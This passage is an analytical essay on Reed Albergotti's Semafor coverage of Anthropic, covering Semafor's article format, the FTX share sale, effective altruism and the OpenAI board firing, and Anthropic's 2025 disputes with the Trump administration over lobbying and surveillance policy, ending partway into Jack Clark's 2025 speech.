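# Reed Albergotti's reporting on Anthropic and the politics of AI safety

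## Albergotti, Semafor and the form of its articles

Reed Albergotti is an American journalist and the founding technology editor of Semafor, a news site for readers in business and government. Since 2023 he has covered Anthropic, a leading AI company, including its early funding, its lobbying in Washington and its disputes with the second Trump administration. Semafor puts a reporter's findings and opinions under separate headings. This makes Albergotti easier to hold to account than most reporters, because readers can compare his opinions and forecasts with what happened later. But they can only do this reliably if the material is under the right heading, and his articles on Anthropic sometimes put it under the wrong one.

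Albergotti spent twelve years at The Wall Street Journal, on beats that ranged from sports to white-collar crime. In 2010, according to Talking Biz News, he uncovered emails detailing doping on the cyclist Lance Armstrong's team. His later coverage led to *Wheelmen*, a bestselling book on the scandal that he wrote with Vanessa O'Connell. He then spent four years at The Information, a technology news site, before The Washington Post hired him. In its announcement, which Talking Biz News printed, the Post credited his reporting on sexual harassment in venture capital with bringing about new legislation in California. He covered Apple and other hardware makers there until Semafor recruited him to run its technology coverage. His speaker biography at RAISE Summit, a technology conference, also lists a George Polk Award, one of the main American journalism prizes. The Armstrong story began with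 emails, whereas most of his exclusives on Anthropic rely on anonymous sources, which leaves readers much less to check.

Ben Smith, formerly the media columnist of The New York Times, and Justin Smith (no relation), formerly chief executive of Bloomberg Media, launched Semafor in October 2022. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Semafor plans investment and expansion after celebrating first profitable year* that the company has just over 100 staff and more than a million email subscribers. Its income comes from companies that sponsor its newsletters, podcasts and events to reach decision makers, so Albergotti is writing partly for the executives and officials he covers.

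### Anthropic and the camps around it

Anthropic makes the Claude chatbot. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company more narrowly focused on AI safety, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. The company was about five years old when Kahn (2026) described its dispute with the Defense Department in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest*. Two of the founders recur in Albergotti's articles: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, the head of policy according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Because Anthropic sells the kind of system it warns about, people can take its warnings as either conviction or salesmanship.

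The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and advocates who want companies to take precautions when developing advanced AI, because they think it could cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Effective altruism, or EA, is a wider movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members and funders give priority to risks from AI. Gulf Times' *Commercialisation altruism ChatGPT the good vs bad AI debate* traces the field of AI safety to EA's turn toward preventing human extinction. This account is a bit too simple, since some researchers were writing about dangerous AI before anyone used the name "effective altruism", but the two movements do share people and money. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who ran the failed crypto exchange FTX, invested in both Anthropic and Semafor.

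Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI faster, with few new rules. According to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023), self-described "effective accelerationists" believe that AI won't kill everyone and that the field should speed up. Albergotti (2025) uses the word more loosely in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, applying it to people inside the Trump administration.

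Albergotti tends to present the politics of AI as a contest between these two sides. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, Albergotti (2025) described a "broader battle" between the AI "safety" movement (the quotation marks around "safety" are his) and an administration and rival companies that want to move faster. This division is workable, but it has no obvious place for a civil liberties lawyer who worries about police surveillance now and has no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, even though the article was about surveillance.

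### The parts of a Semafor article

Semafor calls its article format the "Semaform". In *What is a Semaform, anyway?*, Chua (2022), the site's executive editor at the launch, argued that ordinary news stories mix facts and analysis so tightly that readers have trouble telling them apart, and that these stories don't always present opposing views honestly. The Semaform therefore gives each kind of material its own heading. Smith (2022) argued in *Welcome to Semafor* that readers accept that reporters have views and want those views kept apart from the facts.

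A Semafor co-founder explained some of the working rules in an interview with Business Standard, *We will embrace rising power of individual journalism*. The opening part is headed "The Scoop" when the reporter has an exclusive and "The News" otherwise. For the part on disagreement, the reporter and the newsroom look for an outside source with the most intelligent opposing analysis. Chua's list also includes "The View From", for perspectives from other places, but not "Know More" or "Step Back", two headings for background that Albergotti often uses.

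His article of 30 May 2025, on Anthropic's opposition to a federal AI bill, has six parts:

| Part | Its job | What Albergotti put there |
|---|---|---|
| The Scoop | New facts | Reporting from unnamed people, with a note that Anthropic declined to comment |
| Know More | Background | Changes in federal AI policy and the spread of state laws |
| Step Back | Wider context | Competition with China over AI and chips, plus a further claim from an unnamed person |
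| Reed's view | The reporter's opinion | A judgment of Anthropic's strategy and a forecast for the bill |
| Room for Disagreement | An opposing view | A passage from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Notable | Good work elsewhere | A long quotation from Jack Clark, speaking at a Semafor event |

The first four parts do roughly what Chua described, but "Room for Disagreement" does not. In the "Reed's view" section, Albergotti argued that Anthropic's lobbying in Congress would probably make little difference, though it might pay off in the long run. The ACLU passage in "Room for Disagreement" defends President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had repealed. It is a real objection to the administration's policy, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's lobbying was futile or shrewd. Nobody makes the case that the lobbying could sink the bill, or that Anthropic was acting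 from commercial interest.

The Notable section also departs from the plan. Chua meant it for strong journalism from other outlets, but here it contains a quotation from Clark at Semafor's own conference. The quotation is useful because it adds the view of the company, which had otherwise declined to comment for the article.

### Seven articles out of many

Most of the cases below come from seven of Albergotti's articles. The earliest, Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers* (2023), is about the sale of Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic. It has two opinion parts, "Liz's view" and "Reed's view", and only "Reed's view" can count as Albergotti's opinion. Three are from 2025: the May article, the September one on law enforcement's use of Claude, and the October one on the White House's public attack on Clark. Two from February 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic,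 Pentagon rift* and *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, deal with the Defense Department. The last, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (June 2026), is about a government order restricting access to Anthropic's strongest models.

Albergotti has written far more than the seven articles discussed here. They were chosen for their bearing on AI politics, so they will make him look more preoccupied with Anthropic's disputes than he is. In June 2026 his Semafor author page, *Reed Albergotti*, showed eighteen recent pieces, on subjects from Microsoft hardware to a proposed California software tax. Two of the headlines named Anthropic, one about a $65 billion fundraising and the other about a deal for computing power.

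The format also varies considerably across the seven articles. The FTX article has a Room for Disagreement that answers the opinions above it. Albergotti and his colleague were cautious about holding on to the Anthropic shares, and the section presents the case that selling them could be a historic missed opportunity. It quotes no outside source, so the writers seem to have made the opposing case themselves. The September 2025 article, both February 2026 articles and the June 2026 article have no Room for Disagreement, though they contain some of his sharpest criticism of Anthropic. Nobody replies to Reed's view in any of these four, although both February articles carry denials from an Anthropic spokesman under The Scoop, and the second ends with a pointer to an argument on the legal site Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI.

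### What the headings do not mark

The day after Semafor launched in 2022, Jon Allsop questioned its separation of news from opinion in *Semaform and function*, an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. He noticed that some of the opinion parts read like more reporting, and that at least one quoted sources. He liked the admission that reporters have views. His deeper worry was whether anyone can separate news from analysis, since reporters already analyze when they choose a story and decide which facts to put at its center.

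Albergotti's articles support the complaint about blurring fact and opinion. In the first February 2026 article, the "Reed's view" section contains reporting. Albergotti had talked with people at Palantir, the data company that supplied Claude to the military, and he states that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of its customized applications. He uses this claim, which comes from unnamed sources, to support his opinion that concern about Claude in military operations was premature. The June 2026 article includes a forecast, possibly a correct one, among the facts. Under "The News", Albergotti predicts that if the order is real policy and extends to other companies, developing the most powerful models will become unprofitable and perhaps illegal.

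Smaller judgments are harder to spot. In the September 2025 article, Albergotti quotes OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and adds that the ban implies consent for legal monitoring by law enforcement. This is his interpretation of OpenAI's rules, and it matters because it makes Anthropic look stricter than OpenAI. Both this interpretation and the phrase "splashy media tour", which describes Anthropic's visit to Washington, appear under The Scoop.

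Semafor's separation of fact from analysis does not extend to headlines. Pixel Envy's *Checking in on Semafor's Separation of Factual Information and Analysis* found an early example by another Semafor reporter, in which the headline attributed a fall in the drug company Eli Lilly's share price to a fake tweet, although the Know More section said the cause was unclear. The headline of Albergotti (2026), *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, has a milder form of the same problem. The article opens by reporting that the company's big backers had stayed silent, but public silence is not enough to support the headline, since investors can also lobby in private.

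Reviews by AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news outlets, show the same limits. According to AllSides' *Semafor*, a panel in 2022 praised the divided structure, and a second panel in 2024 found a moderate left-leaning slant in the adjectives and the choice of stories, neither of which the headings mark. The rating is weak evidence about Albergotti, because the articles AllSides lists from the 2024 review cover subjects such as elections, immigration and war, and none is about AI.

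Defector's *Semafor Is The Problem* was harsher, treating the format as an ordinary news article with patronizing subheadings. That criticism undersells the format. In the second February 2026 article, a senior Pentagon official tells Albergotti that the government will use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to compel Anthropic if the company doesn't give way. Under the subheading "Reed's view", Albergotti forecasts that this is the most likely outcome. The format separates the official's threat from Albergotti's forecast, which a conventional article could easily have run together, so readers can tell who was wrong if it didn't happen.

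The more serious weakness is the choice of sources. The September 2025 article takes its account of Anthropic's refusals from two anonymous senior administration officials, and Anthropic declined to comment. Even if every sentence under The Scoop is accurate, the article shows the company's policy as its opponents saw it. Anthropic is partly responsible, because Albergotti could hardly print a defense the company wouldn't give him. When its spokesman did talk, in February 2026, Albergotti quoted his denials at some length. But Albergotti could also have asked someone outside both the company and the government whether the policy was as vague as the officials thought, and the September article quotes no such person.

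## Anthropic's money and effective altruism

Some of Anthropic's early money came from people in or near effective altruism (EA). Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX and its sister company Alameda paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic, according to Bitcoinist. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of the EA movement, joined a $124 million investment in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Albergotti has covered both Anthropic's finances and EA, but mostly in separate articles.

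### The FTX stake

In June 2023, Albergotti and Liz Hoffman reported for Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, that bankers at Perella Weinberg were quietly offering FTX's Anthropic shares to investors. The bank was handling FTX's bankruptcy. FTX appeared to hold $500 million of the stock when it collapsed, and the reporters couldn't tell how Bankman-Fried had arrived at that number. The simplest explanation is that he had paid that much for the shares. Anthropic was two years old and valued at $4.6 billion. The reporters expected the stake to sell for "nine figures", which would go to FTX's former customers.

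In the "Reed's view" section, Albergotti put Anthropic in "an elite category", the handful of companies making the large models that hundreds of other AI startups build on. He thought its technical talent might take it to the top or close to it. But Anthropic was competing with giants, OpenAI had a head start and a partnership with Microsoft, and there was "always the possibility that it gets crushed". A bet on its continued growth might suit venture capitalists, he wrote, but bankruptcy trustees weren't especially good at such bets or comfortable with them.

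The trustees kept the stake anyway, at least for a while. In March 2024 the FTX estate filed to sell most of it for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer, a company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, was to buy nearly $500 million worth. A little over two months later the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, which Bitcoinist says brought the total to about $1.3 billion. If the stake was still 8%, that total valued the whole company at around $17 billion, more than three times its value when Albergotti was writing. FTX expected to repay its customers in full, partly thanks to these shares.

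Albergotti's caution was still reasonable. FTX's customers had never chosen to gamble on an AI company, and they would have borne the loss if the shares had fallen. But Hoffman's part of the article included an example of the opposite danger, selling too early. That March, FTX's advisers had sold the rights to a batch of crypto tokens for $96 million, and by June those rights would have been worth $730 million.

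By late 2026, even the 2024 sales looked early. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). FTX's original 8% stake would be smaller today because Anthropic has issued many new shares since FTX invested, but even a 2% stake would be worth $35 billion. The article's Room for Disagreement section, which made the case against selling early, now looks more accurate than either opinion section.

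"Gets crushed" is hard to score as a forecast because Albergotti attached no odds to it and allowed that Anthropic might win. His more interesting miss involved Google and Amazon, which he had listed among the other makers of large models. Nobody in the June article considered that companies that might crush Anthropic might also fund its growth. Four months later, Politico reported that Amazon was expected to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and that Google was in talks about joining a further $2 billion investment.

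The June article also didn't mention EA or AI safety. It reported that Claude could find a changed sentence in *The Great Gatsby* in 22 seconds, but not that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, or that the man who bought the shares belonged to a movement worried about AI. These omissions are defensible in an article about a bankruptcy sale, since creditors care about the price, but they meant that Albergotti's first major piece on Anthropic's money treated the company as an ordinary hot startup.

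### EA and the firing of Sam Altman

Albergotti turned to EA itself on 21 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He and Louise Matsakis, then his colleague at Semafor, reported that three of the board's six members had "deep ties to effective altruism": Helen Toner, a think tank researcher; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Albergotti and Matsakis described a fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as generally sympathetic to EA in his views on AI. These four formed the majority that removed Altman.

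The article blamed EA's insularity and lack of practical experience for the botched firing. Matsakis alone wrote its opinion section, so the section's judgment of the movement can't be attributed to Albergotti. He shares responsibility for the jointly bylined reporting, including the count of directors.

The article opened with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to EA-linked nonprofits. The reporters wrote that he was now questioning the merits of running companies on the philosophy of effective altruism. He told them that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world shouldn't rely on such schemes working as intended.

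A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the article poor journalism and objected that Tallinn's remarks weren't "against EA". The commenter is right about the remarks, although the reporters hadn't quite written that Tallinn had turned against the movement. But their paraphrase left out the word "voluntary", which matters because someone who thinks a company's promises to restrain itself are fragile may well want governments to impose binding rules, as many people in the AI safety movement do. On that reading, Tallinn was calling for more of what the movement wants.

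The same commenter disputed the claim about D'Angelo, as did the journalist Garrison Lovely, in more detail, in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published a day after the article appeared. The article's evidence was that D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and echoed EA's concerns about AI, but it gave no links for the last claim. Lovely asked several longtime effective altruists, and none thought D'Angelo was one. He also searched the EA Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

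The objection holds without the count of forum mentions, which is crude evidence. If business with Moskovitz makes someone an EA insider, Altman was one too. Politico had reported a month earlier that Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Moskovitz funds, gave OpenAI $30 million the following year. Other journalists covering the firing were more careful. Fortune (2023) quoted a description of "at least two" directors with EA ties, Toner and McCauley. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* likewise describes those two as working in the movement and D'Angelo only as a co-founder of Quora.

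This correction matters because two directors out of six can't fire a chief executive. Toner and McCauley needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, each of whom had co-founded a company worth billions, so a movement's lack of business experience doesn't easily explain the vote. In Obsolete, Lovely also objected to applying the label to Sutskever, pointing out that Alan Turing worried about superintelligent machines long before EA existed. He conceded that Semafor was right to challenge OpenAI's earlier claim that none of its directors were effective altruists, and he thought EA should have more respect for experience.

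The commenter also criticized the article's sourcing. The article stated that the board hadn't consulted lawyers or a communications firm. According to the commenter, the reporters based this on a tweet citing a Wall Street Journal article that mentioned neither. The claim might still have been true, but if the commenter traced it correctly, the reporters had no good grounds for printing it.

The board's motive for firing Altman is also disputed. About a week after his return, Semafor reported that the board hadn't fired him over the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its progress, citing a person familiar with the negotiations. The only public explanation was still that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. In May 2024 OpenAI's new directors wrote that a review had also ruled out concerns about pace, as covered in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self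 governance by former board members* (2024). They were answering former directors who said that safety concerns had made the firing necessary. Both groups had a decision to defend, so neither account settles the matter. The article's opening claim, that EA was "at the heart of the ongoing turmoil", depends on the board's motive, but the complaint that EA's people were clumsy in a boardroom does not.

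### Bankman-Fried's $10 million

Lovely's most damaging charge was that the November article used Bankman-Fried as evidence about EA without telling readers he had once been Semafor's biggest outside investor. He had put in $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch. The omission looks odd because the article did mention that he had backed a prediction market that Tallinn cited.

By then Semafor had ended its financial tie to Sam Bankman-Fried. In January 2023 its chief executive, Justin Smith, announced a plan to buy back the stake and hold the money in a separate account until the authorities decided where it should go, according to Reuters' *Media startup Semafor plans buyout of Sam Bankman-Fried’s investment*. Later that year the company raised $19 million from other investors. Editor & Publisher's *Semafor banks $19 million in new funding* gives a new total of $34 million,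 which equals the original $25 million minus $10 million, plus the $19 million. Semafor said the repurchase money would go to FTX's creditors.

So Bankman-Fried had no financial hold over Semafor in November 2023, and Lovely didn't claim otherwise, writing that Bankman-Fried was "once" an investor. But the June article, also published after he was out, disclosed in a short parenthesis that he was "no longer an investor in Semafor". If the former stake was worth mentioning in an article about selling his shares, it was at least as relevant in one that used his disgrace against the movement he belonged to. The charge is therefore fair in that Semafor departed from its own practice. It is much weaker as a suggestion of bias, because it's not obvious which way a repaid investment from a disgraced backer would push a reporter.

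The June disclosure left out the size of the investment and the plan to send the money to FTX's creditors, who were also waiting for the proceeds of the Anthropic sale.

### What Politico documented in Washington

The OpenAI article traced EA's influence to board members and their beliefs. Politico had already examined EA funding for policy staff in an October 2023 investigation. It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022 and supported with nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon paid the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows specializing in AI or biosecurity worked in the offices of the three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

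Politico also described Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust months after RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

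Critics linked these ties to regulatory capture. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would help to bring in licences for advanced AI that only a few large companies could obtain. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would burden the biggest developers most and leave smaller ones alone. Who is right depends on where a law sets its threshold and whether small companies plan to stay below it. The critics also have to explain why Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which he said "looks like picking winners".

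Politico's evidence of access to policymakers is stronger than its evidence of influence on policy. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. The senators' offices that commented said members made their own decisions, and Horizon denied choosing fellows for their beliefs or directing them to particular offices. The clearest attempt to shape a law came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, who wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff.

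Another Semafor reporter covered part of this subject. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that most of the new AI policy groups in the capital had links to EA, and that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. She was the sole author of the article, including its opinion section, and she referred readers to Politico for more. She documented money going to groups that lobby the government from outside, whereas Politico documented salaries for people working inside it. The November article that Albergotti co-wrote documented neither. Politico and Matsakis are therefore better sources for the argument that EA money shaped AI policy, but that argument would also need evidence of what the money changed.

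### Fundraising and computing power in 2026

Albergotti's 2026 articles on Anthropic's finances also don't mention EA. They are mostly about a shortage of computing power, or "compute". *Anthropic-SpaceX compute deal shows how tokens are taking over the economy* (Albergotti, May 2026) explained why Elon Musk's company had agreed to rent data center capacity to a rival. Musk's AI business, xAI, had built its Colossus data center very fast but was slow to develop the software that lets a model operate other programs. Anthropic had the opposite problem, because its products used far more tokens, the small units of text that models process, than it had planned for. This showed "just how much Anthropic underestimated its own success". Albergotti's larger point was that compute is interchangeable enough to trade like a currency. He wrote that an AI company can rent its spare compute to a competitor,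 whereas a clothing chain can't sell its excess stock in a competitor's shops.

Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gave motives that Albergotti left out. Musk wanted revenue from idle machines before SpaceX's stock market listing, and a chance to annoy Altman. He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

Safety appears only in the article's Room for Disagreement section. Musk had written that his company could withdraw from the deal if Anthropic's AI did things harmful to humanity. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. His point seems to deserve more prominence than the bottom of the article. Later that month, in Semafor's *What’s behind Anthropic’s $65B raise?* (2026), Albergotti put the cost of the deal at $1.25 billion a month. A supplier that important is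 a financial risk if it can leave on safety grounds, whether or not Musk is sincere.

The article on the $65 billion raise, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion, relied on Matt Jacobson of ICONIQ Capital, who had led several of its funding rounds. Jacobson said the company risked buying either too little compute to serve its customers or so much that it went bankrupt. He has a financial interest in Anthropic, and Albergotti quoted nobody more skeptical. But later figures support the emphasis on compute. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

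Anthropic (2026) described the same fundraising differently, listing safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) first among the uses of the money and compute second. But the order in a press release is weak evidence of how the money will be divided. The SpaceX contract alone would cost $15 billion a year, nearly a quarter of the sum raised, so Albergotti was probably right to concentrate on compute.

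He also had good reason to drop EA as a source of funds. The lead investors in the 2026 round were Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, all conventional investment firms, and the round was more than 500 times the size of the one Moskovitz joined in 2021. Money may now flow from Anthropic to EA instead. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy, so the company's rise could pay for a good deal of AI safety work. Neither 2026 article covers this possibility.

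They also leave out what Anthropic might give up for safety. Huamani reported that on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared Anthropic to a driver who could do 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 while working out how to go faster safely. If that is accurate, Anthropic is giving up some speed, and presumably some revenue, and its new shareholders would want an account of its finances to include that. Albergotti had described the company's limits as a shortage of chips and a failure to predict demand.

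## Anthropic against the White House in 2025

In 2025 Albergotti wrote three articles about Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration. They covered the company's lobbying on state AI laws, its refusal to let police agencies use Claude for surveillance, and the motives behind its warnings about AI. The October article is an opinion column with little new reporting, but it raises the hardest question, which is whether a company that sincerely fears AI can still profit from spreading that fear.

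### Lobbying against preemption

On 30 May Albergotti reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a federal preemption measure that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The moratorium was part of Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Anthropic's opposition was newsworthy because most technology companies were courting the administration at the time.

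One person also described a recent White House meeting at which officials complained about Anthropic's ties to the Biden administration. The company had hired two former Biden officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and a third, Ben Buchanan, was an adviser. Albergotti pointed out that Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, naming legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and lobbyist Mary Croghan. This was a fair addition, because Anthropic had declined to comment on the complaint.

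Albergotti didn't say whether the people he cited overlapped, so the article could rest on two sources. But Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, confirmed its central claim that the company had opposed the moratorium, which he said would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. He described this as disagreement with "a single proposed amendment", whereas Albergotti's headline presented Anthropic as an opponent of "Trump's big bill". The article doesn't suggest that Anthropic objected to the rest of the package.

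Albergotti's reporting on the Persian Gulf is thinner. The administration had agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, partly in return for investment. One person said Buchanan opposed the deal, but Albergotti didn't report that he was acting for Anthropic. Buchanan had helped design the Biden rule that restricted such exports, so he may simply have been defending his own earlier work. At the end of the article, Albergotti quoted more ambivalent remarks by Jack Clark at a Semafor event. Clark saw the appeal of spreading American technology, but he compared the new data centers to factories that could make "both cars and tanks" and wanted a close look at their security.

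### The forecast and the Senate vote

Albergotti predicted that the lobbying would make little difference because the bill faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts, which he thought might make opposition unnecessary. He wrote that Anthropic would have done better to influence the White House's executive orders. A month later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The final margin makes the forecast look better than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, had tied the moratorium to broadband and AI grants to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget measures out of budget bills. According to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, most people had not expected it to survive that rule, but it did. Senator Marsha Blackburn, its loudest Republican opponent, then agreed to a compromise, which Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*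 describes as a five-year pause with exemptions for certain state laws. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), campaigners warned of a loophole that could undo Tennessee's protections for children and artists, and Blackburn backed out. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strip the provision only after the deal had collapsed.

So the moratorium wasn't doomed. Axios credited its defeat to governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative pundits, religious organizations, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups, without mentioning Anthropic. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* adds that some tech companies opposed it too, but focuses on the split among conservatives. Populists such as Steve Bannon had attacked the measure as a gift to tech giants, and an AI company was unlikely to win over their allies in the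 Senate. Albergotti was therefore probably right that Anthropic's lobbying didn't decide the matter, but his suggestion that the moratorium would have failed without a fight is less well supported.

His advice about executive orders has held up better, since the fight over preempting state AI laws later spread to the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. Congress also returned to preemption, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. But in giving his advice, Albergotti didn't explain how Anthropic could have influenced officials who, by his own account, already saw it as an obstacle.

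### Refusing surveillance work

On 17 September Albergotti reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for tasks that the company's usage policy prohibits, including surveillance of US citizens. His sources, two anonymous senior administration officials, said the policy limited use by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and they suspected Anthropic of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. The refusals mattered because, according to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

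Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor, but a representative talked to Gizmodo. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that the company had built a version of Claude for the intelligence community. A separate source told Gizmodo that agencies used Claude for national security work such as cybersecurity, but that the policy restricted domestic surveillance. This supports the core of Albergotti's article, but not the suspicion about politics.

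The rule is older than the second Trump administration. A policy that took effect in September 2023 already banned "any law enforcement application", with exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed two: back-office work such as summarizing documents, and analysis to find missing persons. Albergotti noted that the position had "long been in effect", but he didn't mention a clause that let Anthropic write different terms for some government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. That clause could allow favoritism, so it gives the officials' suspicion some support. But Albergotti offered no example of Anthropic approving a similar request for a friendlier administration, which would be needed to confirm the suspicion.

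The officials also complained that the policy was vague. A month earlier, in its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic had admitted that its list of exceptions sometimes left customers unsure what they could do. It announced clearer wording from 15 September, with no change in what the policy allowed. The new text, as Gizmodo quoted it, bans tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". This rule is very broad, but it would clearly forbid a wiretap, even one a judge had approved, since suspects don't consent to wiretaps.

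### Is Claude like Excel?

In "Reed's view", Albergotti argued that traditional software doesn't come with such limits. An agency with Microsoft Office, he wrote, doesn't have to worry about whether it is using Excel to track "weapons or pencils", but one that pays for an AI model might find out only later that some uses are off limits.

The comparison works best for a copy of Excel installed on the agency's own computer, because Microsoft has no part in the work after the sale. Claude is a hosted service that runs in data centers, and Anthropic or a cloud partner supplies each answer. Anthropic told customers in its 2024 policy that it would monitor use and could suspend anyone who broke the rules. Claude could also do more of the job, reading thousands of messages and proposing a list of suspects, whereas Excel stores a list that an analyst has drawn up. In this respect Anthropic looks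 more like a contractor than a shop selling tools, and contractors often turn down work.

This reply has limits, because Microsoft also sells Office as an online service, and Anthropic may see much less of what happens on a classified network. But the idea that an agency would be surprised by the ban is weak, because Anthropic had published it under a heading that named law enforcement.

Albergotti's broader question is still fair despite the poor analogy. It's not obvious that a software company should be able to prevent surveillance that the law permits, particularly when the government has few other suppliers. Gizmodo answered that police agencies have often spied on people without warrants, so a company that refuses to take part is protecting itself legally as well as taking a moral position. That is a good reason to refuse unlawful work, but a less convincing reason to refuse work that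 a court has authorized.

Albergotti's contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI depended on reading OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring" as allowing lawful monitoring by the police. But "unauthorized" could also mean without the permission of the person being monitored. OpenAI's next policy, *Usage policies* (2025), in force from late October, suggests that meaning because it barred customers from monitoring people's private information "without their authorization". The later wording doesn't prove what the September policy meant, and OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's request for comment, but the change makes Albergotti's reading seem less certain than he suggested.

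The two companies' rules have since moved somewhat closer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require customers to get the company's approval for any law enforcement use, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now allows police to use Claude for legal research.

| Policy | Police use in general | Monitoring people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Banned, with exceptions for back-office work and missing persons | Banned without the person's consent |
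| OpenAI, October 2025 | No general ban, but human review of high-stakes decisions | Banned without the person's authorization |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | No general ban, but no role in decisions such as arrests and charges | Banned without consent, including in police investigations |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Only with OpenAI's approval | Banned without authorization, plus limits on mass domestic surveillance |

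Anthropic is still stricter than OpenAI on investigations, so Albergotti's conclusion stands even though his evidence was shaky. But an agency that buys from OpenAI now also has to worry about what it uses the product for, so Excel was a poor guide to how companies would sell AI.

Albergotti ended by predicting that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business. He proved right when the Pentagon broke with the company in early 2026.

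### Sacks's charge and Albergotti's answer

The October quarrel began with Clark's speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that with AI they are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about the technology and also "deeply afraid", because developers don't fully understand the systems they are growing and AI had begun to improve parts of the next AI.

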